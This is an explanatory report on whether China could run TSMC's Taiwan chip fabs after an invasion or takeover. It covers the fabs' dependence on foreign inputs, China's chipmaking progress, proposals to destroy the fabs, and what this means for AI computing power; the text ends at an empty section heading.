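# Could China run TSMC's Taiwan chip factories after an invasion, and what would that mean for AI computing power?

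## What TSMC makes in Taiwan and how the question of seizing it arose

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. It makes chips designed by other companies, including Apple, AMD and Nvidia, and sells none under its own name. The industry calls such a company a foundry and a chip factory a fab, short for fabrication plant. Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent most of his career in the United States, founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987. Most of its fabs are still on the island, which China claims as its own territory and has never ruled out taking by force.

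TSMC makes most of the processors that train and run the leading AI systems, so people have long asked whether China could invade Taiwan, seize the company's factories and run them. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could. Others reply that the engineers, know-how and machines would still be of some value to China, and perhaps more over time. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by running a factory.

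### From a design to a server

American companies usually design AI processors and buy the finished chips from the Taiwanese foundries that manufacture them. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), this arrangement developed over several decades as chip manufacturing in the United States declined. The American company's engineers send the finished layout to TSMC as a set of files, which mask makers turn into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

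Inside the fab, machines build the chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto it (a step called lithography), etch or deposit material along the pattern, and measure the result. This takes months for a leading-edge wafer, one made with the newest processes. The coarser layers need only the older method of lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), but the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines.

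To be productive, a fab needs process know-how as well as machines. Its hundreds of machines must run at settings that work together, and engineers find those settings by running wafers, measuring the results and making corrections. Process know-how is the settings, measurements and experience accumulated this way. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, reflects how good that know-how is.

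TSMC gives each generation of its manufacturing process a label. N4 and N3 belong to the 4- and 3-nanometre classes, N2 belongs to the 2-nanometre class, and A16 and A14 come after. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that the label A14 does not mean that every feature on the chip measures 1.4 nanometres.

A finished wafer needs several more steps before it becomes a working AI processor. The processor needs very fast memory right beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit, with far denser connections than a circuit board allows. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, then mount the packaged units on boards and build the boards into racks.

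Of these steps, Taiwan does the wafer fabrication and most of the advanced packaging. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies on the island that work in chip design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. Packaging was also a bottleneck in 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technique because it would meet some of the demand.

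### How much of the world's supply this is

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce, whose figures were reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was third with 5.4%, according to a Taiwanese report on the same count, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These are shares of revenue from all foundry chips, from AI processors to the cheap chips that manage power in a television, so they understate TSMC's hold on the most advanced products.

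The Stimson Center estimates that Taiwan physically makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips AI requires, but it cites no source, so the figure is best read as rough. TSMC's accounts are consistent with it. In the third quarter of 2026, the 2-nanometre process brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 3-nanometre 33%, 5-nanometre 28% and 7-nanometre 10% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). High-performance computing supplied 66% of all revenue the quarter before. That category includes AI processors and other data-centre chips, so 66% is an upper limit on AI's share. When an analyst asked Wei how demand would divide among the various kinds of AI chip, he declined to give numbers and answered that "all of them are in TSMC".

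Customers cannot switch foundries quickly. Wei said that switching takes a customer about five years, and that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven. He has an interest in saying so, but the record of TSMC's own new plants gives his claim some support.

The most important of those plants are near Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC has committed $265 billion. In the table, the state of the site comes from GeekRadar; the timing of machine installation from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*; the process planned for each building from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*; and the latest date for the second fab from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

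| Arizona fab | Process | State of work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building complete since 2025; machines going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction; machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction |
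| Fifth | Not announced | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |

One Arizona fab is producing chips, using a process two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. But TSMC only began early work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Until that plant opens, Phoenix wafers that need TSMC's advanced packaging have to go to Taiwan.

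The second Arizona fab also shows how little a fab's building is worth by itself. Its shell has stood since 2025. Even with its own engineers in charge and every supplier willing to help, TSMC then needs most of a year to install the machines and get the line to make usable chips consistently, and customers also have to qualify their designs on it. A captured fab in Taiwan would start with its machines installed and tuned, so Arizona's timeline is not a forecast for it.

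Elsewhere abroad, TSMC makes older chips in Japan and China, is building a plant for older processes in Germany, and plans a 3-nanometre fab in Japan. It aims to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete. It has given no completion date, and Wei told analysts that the schedule would depend on the market. Most of the remaining capacity would be in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that American capacity would not match the island's however many fabs the United States built, as ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reported. A Taiwanese minister would be expected to say this, but TSMC's construction plans support his claim for this decade.

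### The exchange of 2022

In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, remarks by Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-backed think tank in Beijing, drew attention abroad. Chen argued that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. A country cut off from advanced chips would have a reason to seize the fabs that make them, but the same sanctions could also cut the fabs off from their foreign suppliers.

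That dependence was the core of what Liu said a few weeks later. He spoke to CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) in an interview broadcast on July 31, with Beijing threatening a forceful response if Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Zakaria asked whether TSMC's importance protected the island or endangered it, since Beijing might decide that it needed total control of so valuable an asset. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu replied. An invasion would leave the factory "non-operable", because a plant so sophisticated depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. (CNN's rush transcript has "real time correction", evidently a mishearing.)

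Liu named four things that come through that connection: materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis", which presumably means suppliers' help in finding faults in the machines. He did not mention TSMC's engineers or say whether they would flee, refuse to work or work under duress. He also did not mention anyone blowing up the fabs or switching the machines off remotely, though later retellings often add these. He gave no timescale, so his words fit both a fab that stops within days and one that declines over a year.

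Liu also made an economic argument. China accounted for about 10% of TSMC's business, and an interruption would suddenly deprive China of its most advanced components, so "people will think twice". This is the "silicon shield" argument, that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. It is stronger if China could not run the fabs, but it does not depend on that. As head of TSMC, Liu had good reason to discourage an invasion and calm customers. He offered no evidence in the interview beyond his list, so his claim depends on whether the list is right.

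A remark by Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* is often quoted alongside Liu's. *Founder of Taiwan's TSMC Says "TSMC Would Be Devastated in War* dates the broadcast to October 9, 2022, and CBS News' *The persistent threat of China invading Taiwan* includes the exchange. Chang, then 91, first said that an attacker who cared most about economic well-being would probably hold back. The correspondent, Lesley Stahl, asked what would happen if the aim were to nationalise the company. "If there's a war, I mean, it would be destroyed," Chang said. "Everything will be destroyed."

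Chang did not say who would destroy the fabs, and nothing in the exchange suggests a planned demolition. He seems to have meant ordinary war damage. Chang expected no fab to survive, whereas Liu's argument applies even to an undamaged one. It was Wang Ting-yu, a Taiwanese legislator in the same CBS report, who raised the issue of the workforce. Wang called it naive to think that China could occupy TSMC and then dictate to the world by withholding chips. Even a sausage company, he said, needs a recipe and people who know how to make the product.

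### What people in China have said

Wang attributed the plan he was mocking to "some" Chinese Communists. This is an opponent's summary, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing wants. China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which speaks for the government on Taiwan, said in December 2021 that unification was not about TSMC. At the time, a proposal in a US Army journal to destroy the fabs if China invaded was drawing attention. But China could pursue unification for other reasons and still be glad to have the fabs.

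Chen Wenling's proposal carries more weight than a private opinion because Chen's think tank has government backing, but the proposal did not commit anyone to act.

In August 2026 Hupan Kanju, a Beijing-linked social media account that writes on Taiwan affairs, published a commentary on how TSMC should develop after unification, without discussing the seizure itself. yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026) summarised its answer as three guarantees: political change should not damage TSMC's control over its management or its ability to build up technology; the company should gain from closer ties to the mainland's enormous market; and smaller firms and ordinary households in Taiwan should share in the proceeds.

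This is not a government plan. Hupan Kanju concedes that TSMC's strength comes from long research and global cooperation, and it lists the career prospects of skilled staff among the things a new administration would have to look after. It treats the engineers as people to win over and does not envisage soldiers running the company. It does not explain, at least in yam News's summary, why American, Japanese and European suppliers would keep delivering after an annexation, and a larger Chinese market would not replace them.

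### Four meanings of "operate"

Liu said the fabs would not be operable, but whether he was right depends on what an occupier tried to do with them.

The most demanding aim is to make leading-edge chips at scale, which means producing N3 and N2 wafers every month at close to today's yields and packaging the chips with memory, ready for servers. Only this would give China a large and lasting new source of AI compute, the processing power for training and running AI systems. It is also the meaning that best fits Liu's answer.

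An occupier might instead use up the fabs' existing stocks. A fab holds chemicals, spare parts and thousands of half-finished wafers, so some production could continue until an essential item ran out. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but this accounting measure combines raw materials with unfinished and finished chips, so it doesn't measure how long a production line could keep running. The chips made this way would have some value, but the occupier would not have a working foundry.

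TSMC's production lines for processes older than 7 nanometres brought in about a fifth of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They use DUV lithography, and Chinese foundries already have years of experience with comparable processes. Restarting these lines could matter a good deal to makers of cars, appliances and weapons, but much less to anyone building an AI data centre.

Finally, China could use the knowledge elsewhere. It could move engineers, process records and perhaps some machines to fabs on the mainland while the factories in Taiwan sat idle. Wang's point about the recipe and the people is a problem for an occupier who has neither, but both can be moved. Liu was talking about whether a factory in Taiwan would run, so his answer doesn't rule out using the knowledge on the mainland.

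## What a captured fab would need, and what China could still gain

Even if China captured TSMC's Taiwan fabs undamaged, with every machine in place, the fabs would still depend on supplies from abroad, most of them from countries that would probably join an embargo. Some of these supplies would run out in days and others in months. A few would matter only if China wanted to expand or modernise the fabs.

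### Fuel and power

Electricity would be the first problem. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and gas provides roughly half its power, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). The gas arrives by ship as a chilled liquid and is hard to store. Taiwan keeps about 11 days' worth and will raise that to 14 days from 2027. Focus Taiwan has reported that Taipower, the state electricity company, had up to 40 days' supply of coal. The US Energy Information Administration's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) lists a 146-day oil reserve, but oil generates only about 1% of the island's electricity.

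The fabs might still have power on the twelfth day. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) expects Taiwan to protect chip fabs at first in a shortage and let households and lower-value manufacturers bear the shortfall. An occupier could ration power even more harshly.

China could also replace the fuel Taiwan imports. In 2025 Australia and Qatar each supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas and the United States a tenth, while Australia and Indonesia supplied most of its coal. When the war in Iran cut off Qatari gas in 2026, Taiwan received extra cargoes from the United States and Australia. Some had been bound for Japan and South Korea, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute. Those countries would be unlikely to help an occupier in this way, but China mines more coal than any other country and could ship it across the strait. China would need working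 ports, gas terminals and power lines. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* (Yeh) points out that China might attack the grid and the fuel stores in a war.

Even a short power cut could do lasting harm to a fab. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, quotes a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which warned that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage a fab's equipment and that repairs or replacements would take months or years, depending on the machine. If the power failed during the fighting, the occupier would most need foreign technicians at the start of the occupation, when they would be least likely to come.

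### Gases and light-sensitive chemicals

Fabs use helium, mainly for cooling, and have no good substitute for it. TSMC has more than two months' stock of helium and other materials, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report that TrendForce summarised. It also recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. If the two-month figure assumes that recycling continues, as seems likely, the helium would last only about 6 to 12 days without recycling.

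The United States and Canada supplied 46% of the world's helium in 2025, and Qatar supplied 33%. When Qatar's exports stopped in 2026, American production and storage limited the effect on chipmakers, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. An embargo would cut off the American supply but not necessarily Qatar's, and Russia also produces helium, so China could probably buy enough.

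Photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography, would be harder to replace. It and other special chemicals come from a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023). It is unclear from TrendForce's summary whether TSMC's two months of "other materials" include photoresist. The film also deteriorates in storage, which limits how much a fab can stockpile. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, so Chinese chemical companies have had no commercial EUV line at home where they could prove their own photoresist. Japan could perhaps stop the most advanced lines within months by refusing to ship photoresist.

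### Spare parts, technicians, software and new machines

The machines come mainly from ASML, from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies also supply the parts that wear out and the technicians who replace them. There appears to be no public figure for TSMC's stock of spare parts, or for how long an EUV machine runs without ASML's help. Liu mentioned spare parts in 2022 but gave no figure, and neither does McCallion. An occupier could strip some machines for parts to keep others running longer, but this would reduce capacity and would not help much with a part that wears out at the same rate in every machine.

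China could make its own parts more easily for some machines than for others. Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment now sell well, but Chinese lithography lags far behind, at five DUV machines a year against ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

Suppliers' engineers also diagnose faults with software, often remotely. Losing that help, unlike deliberate remote disabling, would not by itself stop a machine, but each fault would take longer to find and fix. Again, there seems to be no published figure for how long a machine would run before failing. Chinese fabs have run foreign DUV machines for years and have staff who know them. Few people in China have comparable experience with EUV, apart from some former ASML employees.

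The occupier would feel the loss of new machines last. Without them, it could not add much leading-edge capacity or move to the next process, which is why McCallion expects foreign competitors to outpace a captured TSMC quickly.

### Why a partly working fab produces so little

Long before a line stops altogether, its yield can collapse. A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand steps, and a serious error at any one of them can ruin it. Take exactly 1,000 steps and suppose that a chip survives each one independently with the same probability. The yield is then that probability multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

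- At 99.99% per step, 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, so about 90% of the chips work.
- At 99.9% per step, 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, so about 37% work.
- At 99% per step, 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about four working chips in 100,000.

This calculation is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and engineers catch and redo some bad steps. But it shows how a slightly impure chemical or a slightly misadjusted machine can do great damage if the fault affects many steps. If the per-step success rate fell from 99.99% to 99.9%, the fab would have to process about two and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of good chips, and would use up scarce materials that much faster.

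A captured fab would also need its staff to cooperate. Collins and Erickson argue that it is much harder to force people to do a job well than to deter them from acting. TSMC's workers might refuse to serve a company under Beijing's control, quietly sabotage key equipment, or just work less carefully. Collins and Erickson think even slightly less careful work could devastate output.

### From a good wafer to an AI processor

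An occupier with good wafers would still need designs, memory and packaging. With the photomasks already in Taiwan, it could keep making current chips designed by Nvidia and other customers, even without those companies' consent, but it would not get their next designs. China has capable designers of its own, and Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process before export controls ended that business in late 2020. But Huawei would have to redesign its AI chips for TSMC's newer processes, which takes time and good design software, most of which is American or British.

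China would have to get the high-bandwidth memory from abroad, and might not be able to. It might capture the packaging plants along with the fabs, but those plants also depend on foreign machines and materials. A shortage of any of these would leave China with processor chips that it could not turn into complete AI processors.

### What China could gain without a working leading-edge fab

China's quickest gain would be the finished chips awaiting shipment, though it could seize this stock only once. Processors already packaged with their memory could go straight into servers, but TSMC's published inventory figure does not show how many there would be.

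The older production lines might be worth more. SMIC is China's only foundry able to make 7-nanometre-class chips, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that it used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process needed no EUV, so lines that still use it would suit Chinese engineers and add to the capacity that Chinese AI companies most lack. These lines would still need photoresist and parts, but China has far more experience running them than it has with EUV.

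China has already gained much from engineers who moved there willingly. SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, was a senior TSMC employee before leaving Taiwan for the mainland in 2000, and TSMC later won lawsuits over patents and trade secrets. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage*, an early-2025 study of online career profiles, found dozens of former TSMC specialists at Huawei, and others at the memory maker CXMT and several other Chinese companies. Many of them came from TSMC's fabs in mainland China, which make older chips, so the profiles are not evidence that the newest processes have leaked. An occupation would give China access to the people who run those processes, except any who had left the island. Good pay and a future in the industry would probably get more cooperation from them than threats would.

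The engineers' records would also help, but SMIC could not simply follow them as a recipe. The settings fit TSMC's own machines, and SMIC could not copy a 3-nanometre line that depends on EUV. SMIC could still learn which materials and structures TSMC chose, which experiments failed, and how TSMC measures and corrects its errors.

Captured EUV machines would be valuable to study even if they never ran again. China has already built a prototype with parts from older ASML systems, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce (2025). At the end of 2025 the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, one source said the prototype would have been impossible without former ASML engineers.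 This suggests complete modern machines, and people who had maintained them, would speed up the work.

Nobody knows how much a captured EUV machine would help China build its own. To copy the machine, China would have to manufacture its mirrors, light source and moving parts to the same precision. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

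### Two forecasts and the evidence of 2026

In a paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad, McCallion argues that China could not resume production in captured fabs because the United States and its allies control too many essential inputs. McCallion cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain, the vast majority in the United States or allied countries. McCallion therefore considers TSMC a "hollow prize" and its chips a poor reason for Beijing to invade or for Washington to fight.

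McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that Chinese engineers would in time "likely get to a good enough solution", as they had with DUV. McKinney co-wrote the 2021 proposal to destroy the fabs, and there would be much less reason to destroy them if a captured fab were useless anyway. McKinney gives no timetable and does not define "good enough".

SMIC's progress since 2022 supports the general direction of McKinney's argument. McCallion wrote that year that SMIC could not make 7-nanometre chips at anything like the yield or scale of its foreign rivals. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7-nanometre process. The processor's measured density was 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7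 million of TSMC's N6. SMIC reached this density without EUV by splitting the finest patterns into several rounds of DUV printing and etching, which made the process more complex and harder to control.

But N6 is several generations old. A low-power core in one of Apple's chips did 20% more work than the Huawei processor's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 was much less dense than commercial 5-nanometre processes. Ahmad and Wagner think that a future SMIC process could match TSMC's 5-nanometre density without EUV, but that developing it would be harder, slower and more expensive than SMIC's last step.

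AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because they are much larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects N+3 yields to be too low for them. Huawei's phone chip covers about 140 square millimetres, while a large AI processor typically covers about 800. If 80% of the phone chips worked and defects fell at random, only about 28% of the AI chips would work. These percentages are illustrative, not SMIC's actual yields. Low yields might not stop production if the government is willing to pay for the defective chips.

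A more serious weakness in McKinney's precedent is that SMIC made its advances on imported DUV machines. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the advanced type, only in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). SMIC has shown great skill at getting more out of foreign machines than their makers' governments wanted, but it has not shown that it could keep EUV machines running for years without parts or help from ASML, as a captured fab would require.

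China's memory makers have also advanced. Ahmad and Wagner found that some Huawei phones used CXMT memory about one generation behind the Samsung memory in others. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that CXMT announced mass production of its next generation in September 2026. This is ordinary phone memory. High-bandwidth memory also requires stacking many chips and connecting them vertically, so CXMT's success with phones does not show whether it could supply a captured TSMC with high-bandwidth memory.

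On this evidence, McCallion is probably right about 3- and 2-nanometre chips for at least the first few years of an embargo, but too sweeping about the older lines. McKinney's "good enough" is plausible for 7-nanometre-class chips, which China already makes, but for TSMC's most advanced chips it depends on EUV work that China has not finished.

### If the suppliers kept trading

All of this assumes an embargo. Collins and Erickson, writing for Rice University's Baker Institute, imagine a takeover that might avoid one. In their 2027 scenario, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders ships and aircraft bound for the island to stop on the mainland for inspection first. Insurers and shippers stay away, and Taiwan's food and fuel supplies dwindle. But Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and that coal and gas will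 still reach the power plants that serve the fabs. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. SMIC's chief and the head of a Chinese state chip fund then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, which would cost about $153 billion at that price, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts.

In this scenario, no soldiers enter the fabs and the power stays on. If the sale went through, foreign governments would have to decide whether to cut off a working company that their own industries relied on. Collins and Erickson think many would refuse. ASML and TSMC's other suppliers obey American export controls today, presumably because they would rather lose Chinese business than anger Washington, but that could change if Washington had just failed to keep the sea lanes open. Collins and Erickson also point to America's reluctance to put meaningful sanctions on Russian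 oil, which matters much less to American business than TSMC does.

If photoresist, parts and technicians kept arriving, China would control fabs that could keep making leading-edge chips and AI processors. It could also block TSMC's investment abroad and steer new fabs to the mainland. But suppliers would keep trading largely because their own countries still got chips, and Beijing would weaken that incentive if it kept most of the AI processors for itself.

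Collins and Erickson call this a low-probability case that could very possibly fail. Taiwan's government could give itself a special share with a veto over any takeover. American investors held 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei when Collins and Erickson wrote, and US authorities could try to invalidate sales made under military pressure. Beijing would still need TSMC's staff. Many of the executives are US citizens or have children who are, and a change of owner would not oblige them to stay.

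## How the fabs could be destroyed or disabled

China might never get the fabs intact. Morris Chang expected ordinary fighting to wreck them, and others have proposed destroying or disabling them deliberately. Taiwan could demolish the fabs, the United States could bomb them, the engineers could leave the island, or ASML could shut down its machines remotely.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known plan is in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. The title refers to a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

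McKinney and Harris think the United States can no longer deter China by convincing it that an invasion would fail (deterrence by denial), because China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. That is one anonymous person's account of an extremely optimistic plan. In *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) disputes their view of the military balance. In 2024, McKinney himself called an invasion "incredibly hard" in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*.

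McKinney and Harris's other reason for giving up on denial is that a war with China would be ruinous for the United States even if it won, so Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would fight. They therefore prefer deterrence by punishment, in which China should expect that it could take Taiwan but that the penalties would outweigh the island's value. These penalties, which should not require the United States to go to war, include guerrilla resistance, sanctions, and American consent for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

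The article became famous for one penalty it proposed, a threat to destroy TSMC's facilities. In 2020 China made only 6% of the chips it used, and the article argues that losing TSMC would stall China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war and do damage that lasted for years afterwards. That argument is about China losing a supplier. McKinney's 2024 defence of the idea puts more emphasis on keeping the fabs out of China's hands, and concedes that export controls weaken the original argument. The fewer chips China can buy from Taiwan in peacetime, the less it loses when the fabs stop.

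McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders could also declare in advance that they would not let an enemy take the industry. Under their plan, the United States and its allies would offer refuge to skilled chip workers and plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. Taiwan could strengthen the threat by publishing plans to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai.

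The article cites Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its iron-ore mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, so the threat was never tested. Sweden also had less to lose than Taiwan would, because the ore would still have been in the ground after the war.

The other half of the plan is to reassure Beijing. McKinney and Harris argue that China also weighs the risks of holding back, which grow if its leaders think they are losing Taiwan for good. They say Washington should therefore state clearly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any settlement by force. Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected that Washington already says these things, and Cliff agrees with him. In the ChinaTalk interview, Harris replied that Beijing now doubts American statements because of what American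 leaders do. The pair's later monograph lists 27 "firsts" in American dealings with Taiwan, including a phone call that Donald Trump took from Taiwan's president before his first term began.

### Would Taiwan carry out the threat?

If the threat to destroy the fabs failed to deter an invasion, Taiwan's government would have to decide whether to wreck the country's most valuable company while Chinese troops were landing. Destroying the fabs would no longer deter anything. The government would also have reason to keep them, either for the recovery if it still hoped to win or as something to bargain with if it was about to surrender. Beijing can foresee this and might conclude that Taiwan is bluffing.

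The automatic trigger is meant to solve this by removing the choice, but somebody still has to define what sets it off. If it fires at the first landing, Taiwan loses its chip industry even if its forces then repel the invasion. If it fires only once defeat is certain, Chinese forces may already hold the fabs. In the takeover by blockade and share purchase that Collins and Erickson imagine, no invasion takes place, so the trigger would not fire.

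Beijing would also have to know about the mechanism and believe in it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises this problem, citing the strategist Thomas Schelling on the need to communicate intentions persuasively. Taiwan could hardly demonstrate a demolition system in detail without helping China sabotage it.

McKinney and Harris admit that making Taiwan's threat to destroy the fabs credible would be a "major challenge". They think it would still be easier than convincing China that the United States would risk a great-power war. They may be right, but Taiwan, unlike the United States, would be threatening to destroy the core of its own economy.

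### What Americans said about destroying TSMC

Several prominent Americans have since predicted or proposed the destruction of the fabs. None of them disclosed a US plan to do it, though later accounts often treat their remarks as evidence of one.

Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Semafor after leaving office that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands" (*The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*, 2023). He compared the situation to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany, which killed more than 1,000 sailors. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he said he couldn't imagine they would be intact. He did not say that a plan existed, though the interviewer thought he would probably know if one did. In an earlier speech, he had said only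 that he did not think "we would ever allow" China to take the factories intact (Army Technology, *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*).

Later that month O'Brien distanced himself from the Semafor remarks at a press conference in Taipei. According to FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023), he said that the industry would not survive a war with China, and that its people would not want to live under a totalitarian government. This prediction is close to Chang's and does not require the United States to do anything. But it is hard to reconcile with his comparison to the French fleet, which the British sank deliberately.

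At a Milken Institute conference on May 2, 2023, Democratic congressman Seth Moulton said one of the "interesting ideas out there" for deterrence was to tell the Chinese that "if you invade Taiwan, we are going to blow up TSMC" (Washington Times, 2023). He added that the Taiwanese really didn't like it. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel, called it a terrible idea that would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year and halt manufacturing.

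Moulton answered that he was not promoting the idea, only reporting what policymakers were debating, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023). In the Chinese translation by Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, he also replied to Flournoy's point about cost, saying that the United States could suffer just as badly if China gained control of TSMC, with or without an invasion. A clip without his disclaimer then spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, under a title about bombing TSMC to contain the mainland. Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023) reports that Moulton blamed the Chinese Communist Party for the editing.

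Elbridge Colby, another former Pentagon official, did advocate disabling or destroying the fabs. Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy* quotes his social media posts on the subject. In 2023 he wrote that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched, and that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision". In 2024 he called "disabling or destroying" the company "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan. He also argued that if Taiwan was unwilling to destroy the fabs, it would show a lack of resolve and so invite attack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*.

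Colby wrote these posts as a private citizen, but he has since become the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. At his confirmation hearing, he called Taiwan "very important" to the United States but not an "existential" interest (Brookings, 2026). Someone with that view might hesitate to fight for the island and still want to keep its fabs from China. His appointment makes such a plan more plausible but does not show that one exists.

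### Taiwan's response

Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, rejected Moulton's idea within a week. Taiwan News reported him saying that the armed forces had a duty to protect the island's people and strategic resources, and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities. Chiu was answering a question about American bombs, so his words did not rule out a shutdown by Taiwan itself, but his promise to protect the island's facilities makes a scorched-earth threat harder to believe.

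Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, had already told lawmakers in October 2022 that there was no need to destroy the fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued, like Liu, that TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, so it would not be able to produce its chips even if China captured it.

The issue came up again in early 2025 as Colby's confirmation hearing approached. Hioe (2025) describes alarm and anger in Taiwan at Colby's posts, and points out that American bombing of the island would be an act of war.

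### The case against destruction, and McKinney's answers

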